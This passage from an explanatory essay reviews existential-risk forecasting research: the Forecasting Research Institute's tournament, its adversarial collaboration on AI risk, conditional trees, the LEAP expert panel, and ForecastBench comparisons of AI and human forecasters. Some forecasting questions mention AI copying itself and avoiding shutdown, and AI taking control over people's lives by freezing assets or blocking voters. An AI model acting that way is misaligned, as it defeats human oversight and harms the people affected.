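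The article recommends the tournament's methods for informing high-stakes debates but acknowledges "limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve in anticipating rare or unprecedented events", a category that includes human extinction.

### Criticism of the tournament

The most serious criticism concerns who took part. The call for volunteers invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". More than 500 people applied, and researchers selected the experts by reviewing their backgrounds. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. A reader quoted these figures from the full report in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

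Karger accepted that this was a "convenience sample" and doesn't represent experts in general. He pointed out that selection could also have worked in the other direction, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If many others agreed, a representative group of superforecasters would have given even lower estimates. Karger was less worried about selection among the experts, because their estimates resembled those in earlier surveys, but those surveys may have had similar recruitment problems.

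Many participants also found the work exhausting. One wrote under the announcement that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes, and that teammates often took more than a week to give feedback, by which time the details were forgotten. Another participant, Damien Laird, had wanted to set up calls. He had often changed his mind in conversation but couldn't remember doing so in a comment thread. Karger read the debates as they happened and found some excellent, while others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

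He replied that critics can always say participants should have spent longer, and that no earlier study had got this much engagement from experts and superforecasters on these subjects. He agreed that the organisers had asked too many questions and should have structured the debates better. The institute later ran a smaller study that focused on disagreement about AI.

About half of the experts (51%) dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger called this a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds. He was less concerned about the overall forecasts, because those who stayed had hardly changed theirs. His view is reasonable, but the tournament was designed partly to study persuasion, which was half of its purpose, and the dropouts leave its evidence on that weak.

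The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, released two reviews of the report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It later had the AI model Claude compare them with the 2025 article. The resulting *Deep Analysis* is unverified, so its details need some caution. It lists complaints about a lack of training, the way the researchers combined forecasts, and confidence intervals that didn't properly capture the uncertainty. The intervals describe uncertainty about the group's median, so they can be narrow even when every member of the group is very unsure.

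The reviewers also asked whether showing people earlier forecasts had anchored them, and whether the researchers had dealt adequately with dropout. *Deep Analysis* found no written reply from the researchers. It does quote the 2025 article's concession that not keeping participants anonymous throughout may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private. Laird wanted more personal contact, nearly the opposite remedy, and we can't tell from the tournament which would have worked.

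### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute published the scores that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened. The first three rows concern the scores of language models on standard tests:

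| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts clearly did better here, though they also thought the actual outcomes unlikely. But the four questions are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably have got all of them wrong.

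Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024; the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had also expected slower progress than the experts did on AI, where it made their forecasts less accurate.

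The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The experts in Tetlock's 2005 book had also failed to beat such rules. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that kept to their trends, and simple rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat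 extending the trend.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on questions like these would help people decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but if the people who were right about 2024 had mostly given low estimates of extinction risk, or mostly high ones, that would have been some reason to prefer those estimates.

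Reciprocal scoring had already seemed to favour the lower numbers. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%. But the expert figure comes from only five people. The superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting one another well, and were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their success may only show that they know one another's views.

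Neither side was more accurate about real events. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates are more credible.

On the questions scored so far, the superforecasters didn't have a better record than the experts, and the most accurate participants didn't share a view about extinction. This undermines the argument that the superforecasters' low numbers deserve more trust because they come from people with better records. The same results don't support preferring the experts' 3% on the grounds that the experts did better on four AI questions.

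This result doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-range forecasting. The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about 2100, and nobody knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Even a strong correlation would only have shown what good short-run forecasters believe, not whether their skill extends to 2100.

A real correlation could also be hard to detect with 38 questions, because luck has a large effect on each person's score. Suppose forecasting skill and beliefs about extinction had a true correlation of 0.3, but luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores. The expected correlation in the data would then be 0.15, roughly the smallest that is statistically significant with 169 people. Many participants answered only some of the questions, which makes detection even harder.

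The questions were also poorly suited to separating the two sides. Before the scoring, Karger had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their median short-run forecasts were very similar, so the scores could hardly favour either side. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he expected unclear results, and that it was "completely wishful thinking" to suppose two years would settle who was right.

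More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Others cover American spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, global temperatures, and the use of nuclear weapons. Both groups also predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each.

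These questions should be a better test, because the forecasts were made about eight years ahead and the two groups disagree more sharply on some of the questions. But eight years is still less than the ten Tetlock wrote about in 2015. The institute plans to compare these scores with accuracy on the questions for 2050, which will be the tournament's first test of forecasts made more than a decade ahead.

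## The institute's later work on AI

Two groups in the 2022 tournament disagreed about AI, and the institute had no good evidence about which to believe. Its researchers then looked for evidence nearer the present. They started with events before 2030 that should change people's estimates for 2100, then began monthly surveys, mostly about the next few years. They also run a contest in which AI systems forecast events over the next few weeks and months. Tetlock co-wrote several of the papers, but the institute announces most of its findings in its own name.

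### Eight weeks of argument

In 2016 Tetlock suggested settling disputes about AI through an adversarial collaboration, with each side proposing short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in April and May 2023. The main question covered the period to 2100, and most of the short-run questions covered the period to 2030. Tetlock and six others wrote the report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute released with a summary in March 2024.

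Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk and eleven were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. People in the effective altruism movement had recommended them, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Everyone spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

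"Existential catastrophe" here means extinction, or a collapse so deep that the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. These are the median answers:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
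| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Participants rarely persuaded one another. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

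The participants also looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

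Otherwise the two groups wanted to know different things. The concerned participants cared most about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and signs of AI seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk by tracking AI's near-term economic effects or its progress in many capabilities, although these are among the easiest things to ask forecasters about and then check.

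The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mostly about how fast things would happen and how well people would cope. Both expected very capable AI this century, but their dates for when it would replace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would remain difficult. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammal species on most continents after humans arrived. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, though partly because that question also counted large falls in population or well-being short of extinction.

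So near-term questions did little to settle this dispute. The researchers suggest that a single question may never resolve a large disagreement, because if people knew of one that would, they would already disagree less. They also leave open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its estimate for 2100.

### Conditional trees

The institute had meanwhile been working on a more systematic way to find such questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters. Tetlock is the last of its nine authors. The long-run question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the early events have deadlines in 2030, 2050 or 2070.

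Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

One question for 2030 asks whether AI systems will take certain kinds of control over people's lives. Freezing assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's population for over a year would count, as would keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction has a 1% chance and an event like this a 20% chance. If the event happened, the forecaster would raise the 1% to 3.37%, and if it didn't, lower it to 0.41%. These numbers come from the institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration,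 which used them to illustrate a different question. The two revised forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 1%, as they must if the forecaster is consistent, but the forecaster still expects to move by almost a full percentage point on average, a large change from 1%.

An event that would cause far more alarm but is almost impossible would score much lower, because asking about it probably won't teach anyone anything. Events therefore score higher when they are both reasonably likely and revealing. In a full tree, forecasters follow the branches further, from a 2030 event to a 2050 event and so on, and estimate the chance of extinction at the end of each branch.

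On this measure, the questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. But the popular questions were not very informative, and even the best would give the superforecasters only 0.28% of the information they would get from knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. The question about control over people's lives scored 3.55%. The highest score, 6.34%, went to the question of whether AI will have caused large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050, though such deaths would be a rather late warning sign.

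The sample was also tiny, at eight people, and they answered quickly. More seriously, they were predicting their own future opinions, and such judgments are as hard to check as the likelihood ratios in Tetlock's question clusters. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether people change their minds as they expected to. That would show whether forecasters can predict how their opinions will change, but not whether they were right to change them.

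### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers more ordinary questions. It began in June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the first results that November. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Another 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. They are to answer monthly surveys for three years.

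Connacher Murphy and Josh Rosenberg are the first two authors listed on the panel's white paper, and Karger is the corresponding author. Tetlock's role in the panel is unclear, but the forecasts are the panelists' rather than his.

Most of the questions have deadlines between the end of 2025 and 2040. For instance, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Because the questions are specific and many come due within a year or two, the institute can find out who is accurate while the panel is still running. It can also repeat a question to see how opinions change, which wasn't possible in the one-off tournament of 2022.

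The experts disagreed widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts' fields made little difference to their forecasts. Economists were no more sceptical than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry were no more bullish than the rest.

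Answers to precise questions can still be misreported. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader pointed out under the announcement that the two are different. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose an option gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure. The institute corrected the wording.

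The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations. Despite the title, the repeated question was about AI's impact by 2040, not when AI would reach a given ability. The question uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

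| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average impact level by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI manages eight-hour software tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI manages by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up with them. But 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that.

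The last two rows use a measure from METR, which rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and counts those an AI completes 80% of the time. The best AI result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result nearly reached the forecasts for the end of the year.

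The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expected year was 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these years assume that the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The post includes no earlier answers for comparison. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but the definitions and the people were different, so the comparison isn't a reliable measure of how much their forecasts changed.

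### Who was too slow?

The institute doesn't appear to have published formal accuracy scores for the panel yet. The nearest substitute is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, compared various people's forecasts with 18 months of events. He concluded in October that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. He also found that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

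Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but several were still too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average in every group, and AI reached 53% a year early. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the total passed $100 billion in July.

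AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everybody expected. The panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

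Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and many of them measure much the same thing. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Still, the superforecasters had also underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, and underestimating it twice is a reason to discount their views on how fast AI improves.

The superforecasters' errors about AI progress are a weaker reason to discount their views on extinction. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration didn't base their low estimates on slow progress in the near term, and neither side thought progress in most capabilities would be strong evidence about the risk. A forecaster could therefore badly misjudge when AI will pass a mathematics test and still be right that it won't cause extinction. By spring 2026 the superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner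 than the experts did, so they had at least responded to the evidence.

### AI systems as forecasters

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems can forecast. Tetlock wrote the paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (2024), with Karger, Bastani and four others. Its questions concern events that haven't happened when the systems answer, so the results can't be in their training data. Some questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and similar platforms. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best AI.

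By July 2026, the superforecasters' lead over AI models had gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which depend more on judgment about one-off events.

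The economist Tim Harford explains the scale in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Always saying 50% earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Harford points out that all of these scores are closer to 50 than to 100. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 to about 0.138.

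Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected at once in *Not So Fast*. The company complains that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. It also suspects that some systems copy market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 those prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

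The company has a commercial interest, but its complaint about 2024 is fair, and the institute makes much the same point. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but admits that this adjustment "grows less reliable over time". It also says the results fit parity better than an AI victory, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. "Indistinguishable" is a modest claim too. If the Google DeepMind entry and the superforecasters were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 14% of the time.

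Better evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which compares AI systems with a new team of ten professional forecasters. In its *FutureEval Spring Results*, covering January to May 2026, the professionals were still ahead. AI systems did better in that summer's Metaculus Cup, where people and machines compete on one leaderboard. The forecaster Robert de Neufville notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, treats such results as exhibition matches, not strict head-to-head tests. AI systems have probably caught up, or nearly caught up, with very good human forecasters on short-run questions, though ForecastBench alone couldn't prove it.

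Even if AI systems match superforecasters on ForecastBench, that wouldn't show they can forecast 2040 or 2100. ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after it submits its answers, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that the longer-range questions are still pending. Superforecasters' own skill at ten years or more is also mostly unmeasured.

AI's strengths may help less with forecasts that far ahead. De Neufville argues that its main advantage is speed. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week, and it can support almost every step with historical base rates. But there are no historical base rates for human extinction caused by AI.

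*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), which Scott Alexander wrote after talking to people at the institute, lists other gaps. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Staff thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters. Conditional trees consist entirely of such questions. The institute needed two dozen interviews to write 75 of them, but if AI gets good at them, it could fill in thousands of branches for very little money. Someone would still have to check whether the probabilities on the later branches were accurate.

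AI systems also underestimate AI progress, as superforecasters do. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

### What Tetlock himself has said

Tetlock himself made few public statements on these subjects from 2024 to 2026. The clearest come from a June 2026 conference panel with Karger, described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). Tetlock said it was strange to spend so much time improving human judgment when "AI may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans". The institute announced likely parity the following month.

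His other remarks resembled those in his 2015 talks. He said that people often have very limited ability to predict but great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards. He also said that prominent experts have little reason to give numbers, because the best they can do is tie and they may lose status if they are wrong. In the school's account, he didn't mention forecasts of ten years or more, or the danger from AI.
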